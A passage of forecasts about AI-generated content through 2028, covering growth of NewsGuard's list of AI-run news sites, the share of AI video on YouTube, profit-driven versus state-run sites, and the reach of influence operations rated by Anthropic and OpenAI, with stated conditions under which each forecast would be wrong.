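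**Sites.** iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites* reported that NewsGuard's first count, in 2023, found 49 sites. By March 2026 the list had 3,006. If it grows by 300 sites a month, the low end of NewsGuard's recent estimate, it will reach about 12,900 by the end of 2028. It would reach 10,000 by then with an average of about 210 a month. Growth could slow if advertisers stop buying space on such sites, if search engines stop sending them readers or if NewsGuard deletes dead ones. The forecast will be wrong if the final 2028 count, by the current method, is below 10,000.

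If Facebook stops paying for mass-produced posts, some farms will close, but others may set up websites and earn money from advertising there. A payment ban that reduces the number of AI pages on Facebook could therefore make NewsGuard's list longer.

**Video.** Kapwing put the current share at more than 20%. Cheaper clips should raise the supply, while YouTube's stricter payment rules and removals work against it. YouTube also chooses what it recommends, so supply could grow tenfold without changing this share. Scoring the forecast requires someone to repeat Kapwing's test in 2028, and a result of 30% or less would count against it.

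**Profit-driven share.** On present evidence, at most 88% of the list is commercial without the Storm-1516 sites. Farms should keep outnumbering states because a site takes only a few hundred dollars to start and each entrant keeps its own earnings. But one state contractor can add hundreds of sites in a month if it decides that chatbots and search engines are worth targeting. The forecast would be wrong if more than 20% of the list had a known link to influence operations.

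This forecast covers websites only. A Facebook ban would probably lower the profit-driven share of AI content on Facebook, because partisans and states would keep posting without pay. There is no public list of AI pages to test that against. Profit already plays a large part in influence operations, since commercial operators ran three of Anthropic's nine cases.

**Typical reach.** Across Anthropic's eight ratings and four of OpenAI's from 2026, nine of the 12 operations are in Category Three or below. The true proportion is probably higher because the companies tend to publish notable cases. Agents could raise the typical rating by helping accounts last longer and join real communities. The forecast is wrong if more than a third of the operations rated in 2027 and 2028 reach Category Four or above.

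**Highest reach.** "Dark Clark" came close to causing a policy response, which would have put it in Category Six, when a member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban. If the two companies rate 25 more operations, each with a 1.5% chance of reaching Category Six, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.985²⁵, or about 31%. The 1.5% is a guess, and a single war or close election could raise it sharply. The forecast gives a 70% chance that no operation reaches Category Six, so one such rating would be surprising but would not refute it. Two or three would mean that 1.5% was much too low.
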